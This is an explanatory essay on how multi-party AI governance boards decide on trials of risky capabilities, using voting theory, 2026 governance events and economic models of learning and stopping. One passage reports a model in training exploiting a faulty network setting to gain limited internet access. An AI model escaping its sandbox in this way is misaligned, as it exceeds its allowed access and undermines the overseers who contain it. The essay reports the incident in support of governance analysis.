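# How multi-party boards decide on trials of risky AI capabilities: majority, unanimity, vetoes and side payments

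## What a board decides and which rules it can use

A multi-party AI board is a group of people or organisations with different stakes in an AI system who decide together whether anyone may use one of its risky capabilities. One such capability is finding security flaws in software, which helps both the people who repair the flaws and the people who exploit them. The members might be the company that built the system, a cloud provider that sells access to it, and a public agency that deals with the damage after an attack. The benefits and harm from using the capability fall on them unequally.

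Such a board makes four kinds of decision. It can start a trial, which is a limited use of the capability that produces benefits or harm, along with evidence about which to expect. It can widen a running trial by moving it to the next stage. Each stage is one step of a deployment, with its own limit on who may use the capability and for what. The board can also stop the trial and return to the safe option, which is to leave the capability unused, with payoffs every member already knows. After a stop, it can resume the trial, usually with new precautions.

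Two members who interpret the evidence the same way may still vote differently because one earns the revenue and the other pays for the accidents. The result then depends on how many yes votes a proposal needs, whether any single member can block it, and whether those who gain may compensate those who lose. Economists developed most of the theory of such choices for policy reforms in general. Applying it to AI boards extends that work, and existing boards have published little about how they vote.

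### Voting terms on a board of three

Suppose a board consists of a developer, a cloud provider and a public agency. At present, only the developer's staff may use a model to search for software flaws, and the developer proposes to give access to 100 outside security firms. The developer expects to gain $6 million from the change, and the cloud provider expects to gain $2 million. The agency expects to lose $3 million, the cost of cleaning up the extra attacks.

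| Term | Meaning | On the board of three |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | The policy that stays in force when the board agrees on nothing new | Only the developer's staff use the model |
| Quota | The number of yes votes a proposal needs | With a quota of two, any two members can open access to the 100 firms |
| Majority | A quota just above half the members | The developer and the cloud provider outvote the agency |
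| Unanimity | A quota equal to the number of members | The agency votes no and the proposal fails |
| Veto player | A member without whose consent no proposal passes | The agency, if the rules make its yes vote a condition |
| Collegial rule | A voting rule with at least one veto player | "Two votes, one of them the agency's" |
| Pivot | A member whose preference decides the outcome under a given rule | The cloud provider under majority, if the developer is keener and the agency more reluctant |
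| Side payment | Money or another benefit given to a member in return for consent | The developer pays the agency 4 for its yes vote |

A board has *n* members and a quota of *q* votes. Under a simple majority, *q* is the smallest whole number above *n*/2, and under unanimity, *q* = *n*. Any *n* − *q* + 1 members can block a proposal by withholding their votes. On a three-member board, that takes two members under majority rule and one under unanimity. A quota below *n* does not by itself give any member a veto, because the other *n* − 1 members can reach it without that member. To give a veto to one member but not to everyone, a board has to name that member in its rules.

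Under majority rule, four combinations of yes votes can pass a proposal on the board of three: any of the three pairs, or the full board. If the agency has a veto, the developer and cloud provider can no longer pass a proposal without it, which leaves three combinations. If the developer also has a veto, two remain. Under unanimity, only the full board can pass a proposal.

In the example, the board opens access under majority rule, which leaves the agency 3 worse off. Unanimity, or a veto for the agency alone, keeps the status quo, even though the total gains from the change exceed the losses by 5. With the side payment of 4, the developer gains 2, the cloud provider 2 and the agency 1, so all three would vote yes. If a trial is already running, it is the status quo, and a veto can keep it going.

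Real organisations also grant powers other than a vote, and two are common in AI companies. An adviser can make recommendations without voting. A higher body may be able to reverse a decision after it is made, but this works as a veto only if the body acts in time.

### Decisions inside and between companies

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's development and deployment into three stages. In the research stage, staff train and test the model in sandboxes (closed computing environments). In internal deployment, OpenAI's employees use it for practical work, and in external deployment, outside people and organisations get access. A model needs a safety review to advance, so every advance is a decision to widen access. OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders from several departments,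 and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board of directors. The word "may" makes it unclear whether the advisory group reviews every advance.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for severe risks, divides powers more clearly. The advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the committee oversees the leadership's decisions. In 2026 OpenAI still called this framework the foundation of its approach, but by August it was planning a revision, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported.

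The advisory group can advise but not vote, and the leadership can move a model forward without anyone else's prior consent. The directors become involved afterwards. Under the first version of the framework, in December 2023, executives made the decisions and the board could reverse them, according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). In September 2024, OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* described how the committee and the board had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, which the company was then releasing. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in The Verge Today's *OpenAI independent safety board stop model releases*, gives the committee and the full board "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed".

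The directors thus hold a veto over releases, but the leadership's decision stands unless they use it. If the rule instead required their prior consent, their inaction would block the release. The 2024 announcement named four committee members, who could split two against two. No known published rule covers such a tie or sets the number of votes that the committee or the advisory group needs.

OpenAI also stopped and resumed work during 2026. In August it paused internal work on Astra, which it thought might reach the "critical" level of cyber capability in its framework. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the work could resume only after it moved to systems that met a stricter security standard. On 20 September a model in training exploited a faulty network setting and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days, according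 to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has since built a control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It remains unclear who may give that order and who must agree before work resumes.

Everyone in this chain works for OpenAI or sits on its board. The best-documented board with two separate organisations on it is the joint Deployment Safety Board of Microsoft and OpenAI, which Microsoft describes in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023). The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one was reviewed before its first release or its "downstream deployment" (use in further products). The review included trying to discover what the model could do. Microsoft dated the board's processes to 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

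Microsoft has described what triggered a review but not how a review ended. No known public account covers how many people each company sent, how they voted, or whether Microsoft could hold back OpenAI's own release as well as Microsoft's products. If each company had one vote, majority and unanimity would have been the same rule, since a majority of two is two, and each company would have had a veto. With several seats on each side, a proposal could have passed by majority without being unanimous.

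It is also unclear whether the joint board still exists. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes the company's own process for its most capable models, in which early signs of a high-risk capability lead to a deeper assessment. A company can run such a process alone, so the process is not evidence that the board has continued or ended.

### Government approval in 2026

In June 2026 the US government became a party to a deployment decision, though no rule defined its role. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, put Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls a few days after their launch. Researchers at Amazon had got round one of Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic disputed how much that mattered. Anthropic had to switch off both models worldwide and restored access after a negotiation that, by its own account, followed no protocol, the South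 African news site TechCentral reported in July. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). The government could stop the deployment alone, but resuming it required both the government and Anthropic to agree.

Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that the government would approve access customer by customer, according to press reports collected by the blogger thezvi in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*. An unnamed source told Axios that the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Altman said OpenAI had told the government that it would prefer a different arrangement in the long term.

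Each customer now required a separate decision to widen access. OpenAI had to want the customer and the government had to approve, so either could veto access. This is unanimity on a board of two, applied to each customer. It is not public who inside the government decided, or by what vote, if there was one. De Mooy puts the restricted rollout at two weeks and the number of approved organisations at about 100, with no published criteria for choosing them.

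The veto covered only external deployment. Andrew Curran, a commentator whom thezvi quotes, objected to calling the policy a pause because it slowed how quickly laboratories could release models but did not restrict the training of new ones. He expects the gap between what the public can use and what the laboratories have internally to widen. A board that controls only external deployment has no say over harm that arises at earlier stages, such as OpenAI's September incident, which began in training.

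A more general procedure followed under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump also issued in June. It instructs a group led by the National Security Agency to draw up a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to thirty days before release. The White House is keeping the framework secret. De Mooy notes that participation is voluntary and that the order cannot by itself force a company to hand over a model, so the government has no formal veto. But she thinks the laboratories probably complied because resisting would have been worse for them, and the export controls of June show how serious the consequences can be. The GPT-5.6 case did not settle when the thirty days begin, what justifies an extension or what happens when they run out. De Mooy wants release to be the default.

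### Proposed bodies

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that the US securities industry funds and that polices brokers under government oversight. AI laboratories would fund the new body, which would test frontier (most capable) models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Its board would consist mostly of independent technical experts, alongside representatives of industry, government and the open-source community. Laboratories would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the proposal within a day, according to TechCentral.

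Hassabis's plan, as reported, gives independent members a majority on the board but leaves open the quota, the number of votes needed to pass a model. On a board of nine with five independent experts, a quota of five would let the experts pass or refuse a model on their own. With a quota of six, they would need one more vote to pass it, and the other four members could block it by acting together. Under unanimity, one representative of a rival laboratory could deny a competitor its pass. If the board disagreed, a laboratory could still release its model during the plan's voluntary phase, but could not do so in the United States during the mandatory phase.

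In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with legal power to block unsafe models. Such an agency would hold a veto over every developer. It might not decide by vote, since the FAA is run by a single administrator. A power to block, taken literally, lets a release go ahead if the agency fails to act, whereas a duty to pass a test delays the release until someone approves it.

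By the autumn, the large developers were spread between these positions. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared policy statements from five of them, including Microsoft's from 2023.

| Company | Body or process it proposes | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency that tests frontier models | Yes, for a significant risk of catastrophic harm |
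| Microsoft | A new regulator that licenses models for deployment and data centres for training | Yes, by refusing a licence |
| OpenAI | The existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the government's main testing body | Not addressed |
| Google | An industry-funded body under government supervision, to which developers certify their own models | No discretionary power for the government |
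| Meta | Developers share partly trained models and technical staff with the government during training | No; Meta rejects review before release |

Google's entry is weaker than what Hassabis proposed in July. A developer that certifies its own model casts the deciding vote on it, and an outside body that receives the certificate has a veto only if it can refuse the certificate.

The standards body seems not to have started work by early December 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed on 15 September that the biggest AI companies were working on one. Two weeks later, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gave details that The Information, a technology news outlet, had from unnamed people. The three companies hoped to launch the authority by the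 end of the year or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but went on without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The reports left the authority's enforcement powers open, and no voting rule has surfaced. Until both are settled, nobody can say whether a laboratory that loses a vote would have to comply. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, had already said of Hassabis's plan, in remarks quoted by TechCentral, that under voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard".

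VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, describe how several laboratories called for limits within hours of one another on 30 November. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with each laboratory proving its safeguards before it crosses the next threshold. Somebody would have to judge that proof, and a board voting under a quota could do so. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He suggested that the government be able to block training as well as releases, and that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop its successor. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic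 CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he would require the risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally. The government would then have a say two stages earlier than it did for GPT-5.6.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and the makers of small custom models cannot. His complaint is about which board members bear safety costs, in the sense of money spent on precautions. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to go further and ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. A ban would make the safe option mandatory for such systems, leaving a board nothing to vote on. VandeHei and Allen noted that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject. The laboratories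 had signed an accord at the White House on 29 September, but it was voluntary.

International plans are further from a vote. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that twenty-two political leaders called in September for mandatory testing and asked the members of the United Nations to explore a new institution for frontier AI. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them, and the statement did not set up an agency. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, hopes the G20 group of large economies will ratify a global agreement at its summit in November 2027. A treaty binds only the states that accept it. A state that refuses can stay out but cannot stop the others, so it is not a veto player in the sense used here unless the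 treaty needs its consent to enter into force.

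## What a trial teaches and when it should stop

Deciding whether to try a risky capability is hard even for a single decision-maker, because a trial means giving up the safe option's known payoff for an unknown one. Economists call this a two-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who chooses between two slot machines, one of them unfamiliar.

The trial should end when the decision-maker's estimate of the probability that the capability is good falls below a threshold, called the stopping point. In the basic model, the decision-maker never restarts a stopped trial, because the safe option yields no new evidence that could change the estimate. The stopping point depends on whether the trial produces evidence through successes or through incidents.

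### Trials that produce successes

Anesi and Bowen's *Policy Experimentation, Redistribution and Voting Rules* (2018) models a committee that can try out a reform without knowing whether it is good or bad. They had legislatures and international bodies in mind rather than AI boards. If the reform is good, successes occur at random, at an average rate of γ per unit of time. If it is bad, none occur, so a single success proves that the reform is good. In a trial of an AI model that finds security flaws, a success might be a serious flaw that the outside firms would have missed.

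Let α be the belief that the capability is good, starting at α₀. In a short period of length Δ, a good capability produces a success with probability γΔ and nothing with probability 1 − γΔ. A bad one produces nothing for certain. Bayes' rule gives the belief after one period without a success:

α₁ = α₀(1 − γΔ) / [α₀(1 − γΔ) + 1 − α₀]

After *k* such periods, (1 − γΔ) appears to the power *k*. As the periods get shorter, that power approaches e^(−γt), where *t* is the total time without a success. The result is simplest in odds, the chance that the capability is good divided by the chance that it is bad:

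α/(1 − α) = [α₀/(1 − α₀)] × e^(−γt)

A starting belief of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. With γ = 1, the belief falls to 0.52 after one unit of time without a success and to 0.29 after two. A success at any moment raises the belief to 1.

The stopping point also depends on the value *r* of a success, the safe payoff *s* per unit of time, and the discount rate ρ, which measures how much less a later payoff counts than an immediate one. Receiving *s* forever is worth *s*/ρ today, and a capability known to be good is worth γ*r*/ρ.

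Running the trial a moment longer brings an expected payoff of αγ*r* per unit of time. It also brings a chance, at rate αγ, of a success that raises the value of the future from *s*/ρ to γ*r*/ρ. At the stopping point, these two benefits together equal the safe payoff:

αγr + αγ(γr − s)/ρ = s

Solving for α gives the stopping point:

α = ρ / (γ[(ρ + γ)(r/s) − 1])

Strulovici (2009), in *Learning While Voting*, obtains the same result for a single decision-maker in different symbols.

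A decision-maker who cared only about today's payoff would stop earlier, at the break-even belief *s*/(γ*r*), where the trial and the safe option give the same payoff on average. Continuing below that belief is worthwhile because a success would bring a higher payoff from then on, while a further stretch without one would reduce the payoff only a little before the decision-maker stops. Stopping exactly at the break-even belief is worth no more than never stopping, because at that belief using the capability forever and using the safe option forever have the same expected payoff.

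### The example board

From here on, the example board consists of a developer A, a commercial partner B and a public-safety member C. All three start with a belief of 0.75 that the capability is good. If it is, successes arrive at a rate of γ = 1. The discount rate is ρ = 1. Each member receives *s* = 1 per unit of time from the safe option, and a success is worth 5 to A, 2 to B and 1.25 to C. These numbers make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates. A discount rate of 1, for instance, means a payoff one unit of time away counts for only 37% of an immediate one.

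With these values, the stopping point is 1/(2*r* − 1). For the board as a whole, a success is worth 8.25 and the safe option is worth 3, so *r*/*s* is 2.75.

| | Value of a success | Break-even belief | Stopping point | Longest trial without a success | Chance of abandoning a good capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, developer | 5 | 1/5 | 1/9 | 3.18 | 4% |
| B, commercial partner | 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1.79 | 17% |
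| C, public safety | 1.25 | 4/5 | 2/3 | 0.41 | 67% |
| Total payoff | 8.25 | 4/11 | 2/9 | 2.35 | 10% |

B's stopping point is a belief of 1/3, where the immediate loss from running the trial equals the expected gain from learning. At that belief, the trial gives B an average payoff of 2/3 per unit of time, 1/3 less than the safe option. A success would raise the value of B's future from 1 to 2, and successes arrive at an expected rate of 1/3, so the expected gain from learning is also 1/3.

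C wants to start the trial even though its expected payoff is at first 0.75 × 1.25, or about 0.94 per unit of time, compared with 1 from the safe option. If C could stop the trial at 2/3, the plan would be worth 1.02 per unit of time on average. The gain over the safe option is small and depends on C being able to stop early.

The three members always share the same belief, so their stopping points differ only because their ratios *r*/*s* differ. The stopping point for the total payoff lies between A's and B's, since A has by far the most to gain. Adding up the payoffs treats a unit of benefit to A as equal to a unit to C, a value judgement that a public agency might reject. The voting rule determines whose stopping point the board follows, as the next section explains.

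The last column gives the chance that a good capability produces no success before the stopping point. Under the plan that maximises the total payoff, the board still abandons a good capability about one time in ten. It could avoid this entirely only by running trials of bad capabilities forever. Longer trials are worthwhile if the board is more patient. At a discount rate of 0.1, the stopping point for the total payoff falls from 0.22 to 0.05, and the board would wait up to 4.06 units of time for a success instead of 2.35.

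### Trials that produce incidents

In many AI trials, the most important evidence is an accident or an attack. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) analyses new equipment with an unknown failure rate, using the example of lithium-ion aircraft batteries. After these batteries were suspected of causing a series of fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium batteries in its A350.

In the simplest version of the model, a safe capability never causes an incident and a dangerous one causes them at an average rate of λ, so a single incident proves that the capability is dangerous. The longer the trial runs without an incident, the more likely it is that the capability is safe. After a time *t* without one, the odds of danger are the starting odds multiplied by e^(−λt).

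Keller and Rady express payoffs as costs. Let *h* be the harm from one incident and *c* the benefit that the decision-maker gives up per unit of time by using the safe option. The best plan, if the trial is worth starting, is to run it until the first incident and then stop for good. A safe capability then costs nothing. A dangerous one costs *h* at the first incident and *c* per unit of time ever after, which is worth *h* + *c*/ρ at that moment. Because the incident lies in the future, discounting multiplies this cost by λ/(ρ + λ) on average. The trial is worth starting if its expected cost is below *c*/ρ, the cost of using the safe option from the beginning:

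p × [λ/(ρ + λ)] × (h + c/ρ) < c/ρ

The highest acceptable chance of danger is therefore:

p = (ρ + λ)c / [λ(ρh + c)]

Suppose that λ, ρ and *c* are all 1 and that an incident causes harm of 5. The decision-maker should start the trial if the chance of danger is below 1/3, even though the immediate benefit exceeds the expected harm only below 1/5. At a starting chance of 1/4, the expected harm is 1.25 per unit of time, more than the benefit of 1. If no incident occurs for 0.29 units of time, the chance of danger falls to 1/5 and the benefit starts to exceed the expected harm.

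In this kind of trial, the passage of time alone never gives a reason to stop. The board's belief moves away from the stopping point until an incident pushes it across in one jump. In a trial that produces successes, the belief drifts down towards the stopping point until a success moves it back up. A board should therefore become more confident after three months without an incident, but less confident after three months without a success.

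A real trial can produce both successes and incidents. Suppose a good capability produces only successes, at rate γ, and a bad one only incidents, at rate λ. A period of length *t* with no successes or incidents then multiplies the odds that the capability is good by e^((λ − γ)t). If the two rates are equal, the board learns nothing from such a period. If successes from a good capability would be more frequent than incidents from a bad one, the odds fall even though nobody has been hurt.

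An incident may also leave doubt about whether a capability is dangerous. Keller and Rady consider equipment that fails occasionally even when it is good. If a dangerous capability causes one incident per unit of time and an acceptable one causes 0.2, an incident raises the chance of danger from 25% to about 63%. Whether to continue the trial then depends on the losses involved, and there is no longer a simple formula for when to stop. An AI board would have to make this judgement after many ordinary security incidents, since a capable model can be misused somewhere even when its overall effect is good.

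Sharing incident reports makes a trial more attractive. Suppose three companies test the same capability separately, with the costs above, and all stop after the first incident at any of them. Keller and Rady's formula for joint decisions then raises the highest acceptable chance of danger from 1/3 to 1/2, because each company learns from all three trials but is harmed only by its own incidents. If each company decides for itself, it ignores what the others learn from its trial, and the threshold lies between 1/3 and 1/2. The result assumes that the capability is equally dangerous everywhere and that no incident harms anyone outside the company.

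### What an incident-free trial can rule out

These models assume the decision-maker knows that the capability is either safe or dangerous, and knows the incident rate if it is dangerous. A board often knows neither, but after a trial with no incidents it can still calculate how high the incident rate could be.

If each use of a capability causes an incident with probability *x*, independently of the others, the chance of no incident in *n* uses is (1 − *x*)^n. This chance is 5% when *x* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/*n* for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. At a higher rate, more than 95% of such trials would have at least one incident, so when a trial has none, statisticians treat 3/*n* as the upper limit at 95% confidence.

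After 100 uses without an incident, the true incident rate could still be as high as about 3%. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, the board needs about 30,000 uses without an incident. Even that might not be reassuring, since a million uses at that rate would cause about 100 incidents.

Treating each use of an AI system as independent is a strong assumption. A hundred firms that use the same model and safeguard share the same weaknesses, so an attacker who gets around the safeguard at one firm may be able to do so at all of them. The firms that a developer selects for a trial may also be more careful than later customers. In both cases, the trial provides less evidence about a wider release than the number of uses suggests.

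Rare, severe incidents also weaken the case for running a trial. In the example above, a dangerous capability caused one incident per unit of time, with a harm of 5. Suppose instead that it causes one every 100 units of time, with a harm of 500. The expected harm per unit of time is the same, but the highest acceptable chance of danger falls from 1/3 to 0.202, barely above the break-even level of 0.2. One unit of time without an incident lowers a 25% chance of danger only to 24.8%. A small trial therefore provides almost no useful information about such incidents, so its immediate benefits have to justify running it.

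### Harm that the board cannot reverse

In the calculations so far, the decision-maker can return to the safe option without further loss. For some AI capabilities that is unrealistic. A developer can cut off a model's output within seconds but cannot recall attack code that someone has already published. Users may also come to depend on a system so heavily that they cannot give it up.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study an economy whose sectors can switch one by one to a new technology with faster growth. The technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Some sectors that have already switched cannot then switch back. One of their examples is language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove if they are found to harm learning.

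As in Keller and Rady's model, the chance of a disaster falls the longer none occurs. The best policy is to introduce the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage. A sector should switch when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with the technology after a disaster. For an AI board, the natural equivalent is to order deployment stages by how much irreversible harm each could do, starting with the least.

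Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the result with a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, an average of 20 years before a disaster becomes apparent, and a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back. They assume damage of one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years, but it should take almost 60 if the new one grows at 3.8%. Faster growth slows adoption in their model because a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it. The journal version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), adds the condition that the damage must be large as well as proportional to productivity.

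Those decades should not guide an AI board. Acemoglu and Lensman describe great uncertainty about the parameters. They also assume that society learns about a disaster at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, so waiting loses no information in their model. They acknowledge that early use might speed up learning.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows how much depends on this assumption. In the first period of Gans's two-period model, a planner chooses how widely to use AI, from 0 to 1. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this before the second period equals the extent of use, so a planner who chooses half of full use has a 50% chance of finding out. Gans compares this with learning in the laboratory, where the chance of discovery does not depend on use. He calls a planner optimistic if, at the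 outset, the expected benefits of AI exceed the expected harm, and pessimistic otherwise.

| How the planner learns | Use is reversible | Use is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | More use in the first period | Less if optimistic; more, or no change, if pessimistic |
| In the laboratory | No change | Less if optimistic; no change if pessimistic |

Each entry compares the best first-period use with what the planner would choose if no learning were possible. For example, suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 3, and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. Without learning, the planner should use AI fully if the chance of harm is below 1/3 and not at all above that. If use is reversible, a full-scale trial is worthwhile up to a 49% chance of harm.

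When use is irreversible, the best choice is a partial trial. Some use is needed to discover anything, but a discovery helps only the part of the economy that has not yet committed itself. At a 30% chance of harm, the best extent of use in the first period is 59%, whereas a planner who could not learn would choose 100%. At 35%, the best extent is 46%, whereas such a planner would choose zero. These figures follow from the payoff expressions in Gans's 2024 draft, whose printed solutions contain algebra errors. In the published article, Gans (2025) again concludes that the case for delay depends on how regulators learn.

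Neither assumption about learning fits every AI risk. Laboratory tests can show whether a model can write attack code, so a board loses little by waiting for them. They show less about how people will respond once many have the model. Gans points out that a test may capture a system's direct effects but miss those that appear only after people adjust their behaviour. Irreversible harms are the strongest reason to learn as much as possible before anyone outside the laboratory has access.

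*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two ways of learning in one model, where evidence comes both from expanding the use of a technology and from the passage of time. Some side effects become visible only after enough of both. A firm can expand its use of the technology but never reduce it. The firm may know more than the regulator and may give too little weight to harm.

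Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may expand by each date. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would expand if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. It raises the cap when favourable evidence arrives and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Below the cap, the firm may choose its own pace. No other policy offers a better guarantee against the worst combination of private information and motives the firm might have. A firm that stays below the cap does so because it sees value in waiting, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society never loses from this caution.

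The speed limit also solves a commitment problem. A regulator may announce a strict policy and then have reasons to relax it once the technology is in use. Among policies with that worst-case guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never want to replace later, provided the number of possible levels of use is finite. The corresponding rule for an AI board would cap the number of users at each stage, and the board could raise the cap as evidence came in.

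The theorem covers one regulator and one firm that agree on what a good outcome is. Both want more of the technology if it is good and less if it is bad. That assumption excludes a board member who loses from a deployment even when the capability works as intended. The model also doesn't include voting on where to set the cap.

Rapid progress in AI gives a further reason to separate trials from full deployment. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a company that can deploy AI at once, run a limited pilot or wait. If the company learns enough about its own operations from a pilot, its best plan is to start one early and delay the irreversible commitment. Tewari works at a venture capital firm, and his model concerns the adopting company's decision. It does not address how a board should weigh harm to other people.

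## How majority and unanimity set the start and end of a trial

The three members of the example board always agree on how likely the capability is to be good, but if a trial produces no successes, each would give up at a different belief (1/9, 1/3 or 2/3). Anesi and Bowen show that when committee members cannot pay one another, the stopping point the committee follows depends on the voting rule and the status quo.

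In the model, the committee begins with the safe option and meets at short intervals. At each meeting, members take turns, in random order, proposing to start or stop the trial. The first proposal to win enough votes becomes the new policy. If none does, the current policy continues until the next meeting. The committee cannot bind its later meetings, and ending a trial takes as many votes as starting one.

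### The two pivots

The ratio *r*/*s* ranks the members from most eager to most reluctant. Votes to start a trial come from the eager end of the ranking, so with a quota of *q*, the *q*th most eager member completes the quota and is called the reluctant pivot. Votes to stop come from the other end, so the *q*th most reluctant member completes the quota and is called the eager pivot.

On the example board, B is both the reluctant pivot and the eager pivot under majority rule. Under unanimity, C is the reluctant pivot and A is the eager one. On a board of nine with a quota of six, the reluctant pivot is the sixth most eager member and the eager pivot is the fourth. Raising the quota moves the two pivots further apart in order of eagerness.

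A member is a pivot if neither the members more eager than it nor those more reluctant could pass a proposal on their own. This definition also applies when the rules give a named member a veto, in which case pivots cannot be found by counting members.

Anesi and Bowen show in Proposition 1 that, when payments are impossible, a trial that produces no success ends at the eager pivot's stopping point. The trial starts only if the reluctant pivot expects at least as much from a trial of that length as from the safe option. A higher quota therefore makes a trial harder to start but can make it last longer once it starts.

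### Reasoning backwards from the last vote

The proof begins at the end of the trial. On the example board under unanimity, even A prefers the safe option once the belief has fallen to 1/9. All three members know that the trial would not resume after a stop, so each can vote to stop without worrying about what the board might decide later, and the trial ends at that belief.

A wants to continue at every belief above 1/9 and can refuse any proposal to stop. B wants to stop once the belief falls to 1/3, and C once it falls to 2/3, but even together they cannot stop the trial without A. All three members can therefore foresee that a trial will run until it succeeds or the belief reaches 1/9.

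The opening vote is then a choice between a trial that runs to 1/9 and no trial. The board can't choose a shorter trial because nobody could hold A to it, and waiting would only postpone the benefits. C compares the two options and decides whether the trial starts.

Under majority rule, the same argument applies with B in place of A. B and C can together stop the trial at 1/3, and A and B can together keep it going until then.

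### The example board without payments

To see how each member votes, let *T* be the longest time the trial can run without a success. A member's average payoff per unit of time, with later payoffs discounted, is then:

V = [1 − e^(−(ρ+γ)T)]α₀γr + e^(−ρT)[1 − α₀(1 − e^(−γT))]s

The first term is the payoff from a good capability, which the board keeps using unless it has abandoned the capability at time *T*. The second term is the safe payoff after *T*, weighted by the chance that no success has occurred.

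Under majority rule, the trial runs for up to 1.79 units of time. For C, the first term is 0.911 and the second is 0.063, for a total of 0.974. C would get 1 from the safe option, so it votes no, but A and B outvote it. The last two rules in the comparison each require two votes and give one member a veto.

| Rule | Reluctant pivot | Eager pivot | Result | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
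| Majority | B | B | Trial runs to 1/3 | 3.708 | 1.521 | 0.974 | 6.203 |
| Veto for A | B | A | Trial runs to 1/9 | 3.755 | 1.509 | 0.948 | 6.212 |
| Veto for C | C | B | No trial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Unanimity | C | A | No trial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The majority stops too early for the group as a whole, but the loss is small. Running the trial to the group's stopping point of 2/9 would raise the total payoff only to 6.223. If a success were worth 4 to B instead of 2, the majority would stop too late, running the trial down to 1/7, past the group's best stopping point of 0.171. Under majority rule, the middle member's preference decides the outcome, and that member's ratio of benefits matches the group's only by coincidence. In *Policy Experimentation in Committees*, the published version of their paper, Anesi and Bowen (2021) again conclude that the outcome is almost always inefficient without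 payments.

Under unanimity, a trial would run until the belief fell to 1/9 and be worth 0.948 to C, so C refuses to start it. But all three members would do better with a trial sure to end at C's own stopping point than with the safe option. Such a trial would be worth 1.021 to C, 1.333 to B and 2.583 to A. C would accept any trial certain to end before the belief fell below 1/2. A trial ending exactly at 1/2 would be worth 1 to C and 6.0 to the board in total, most of what the board could possibly gain.

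A cannot credibly promise such an ending. Suppose A agrees to stop when the belief reaches 2/3. At that point, A receives 1 per unit of time from then on if it keeps its word, but it can expect 3.34 if it blocks the stop and continues to 1/9. C knows this before the trial begins. An expiry date that A could not block would solve the problem, and so might a payment to C.

Giving C alone a veto does not help. Once the trial is running, continuing it is the status quo, so C needs a second vote to end it, and B will not vote to stop until the belief reaches 1/3. C's only protection is to veto the start, so it does. A board that tries to reassure its safety member with a veto over every decision may end up with no trials, not even short ones that this member would have welcomed.

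### A failure without any veto player

Anesi and Bowen's example shows that this can happen even when no single member can block a proposal. Their committee has five members and a quota of four. A success is worth 2 to everyone. The safe option gives three members 1 per unit of time and the other two almost nothing. The success rate, the discount rate and the starting belief are all 2/3.

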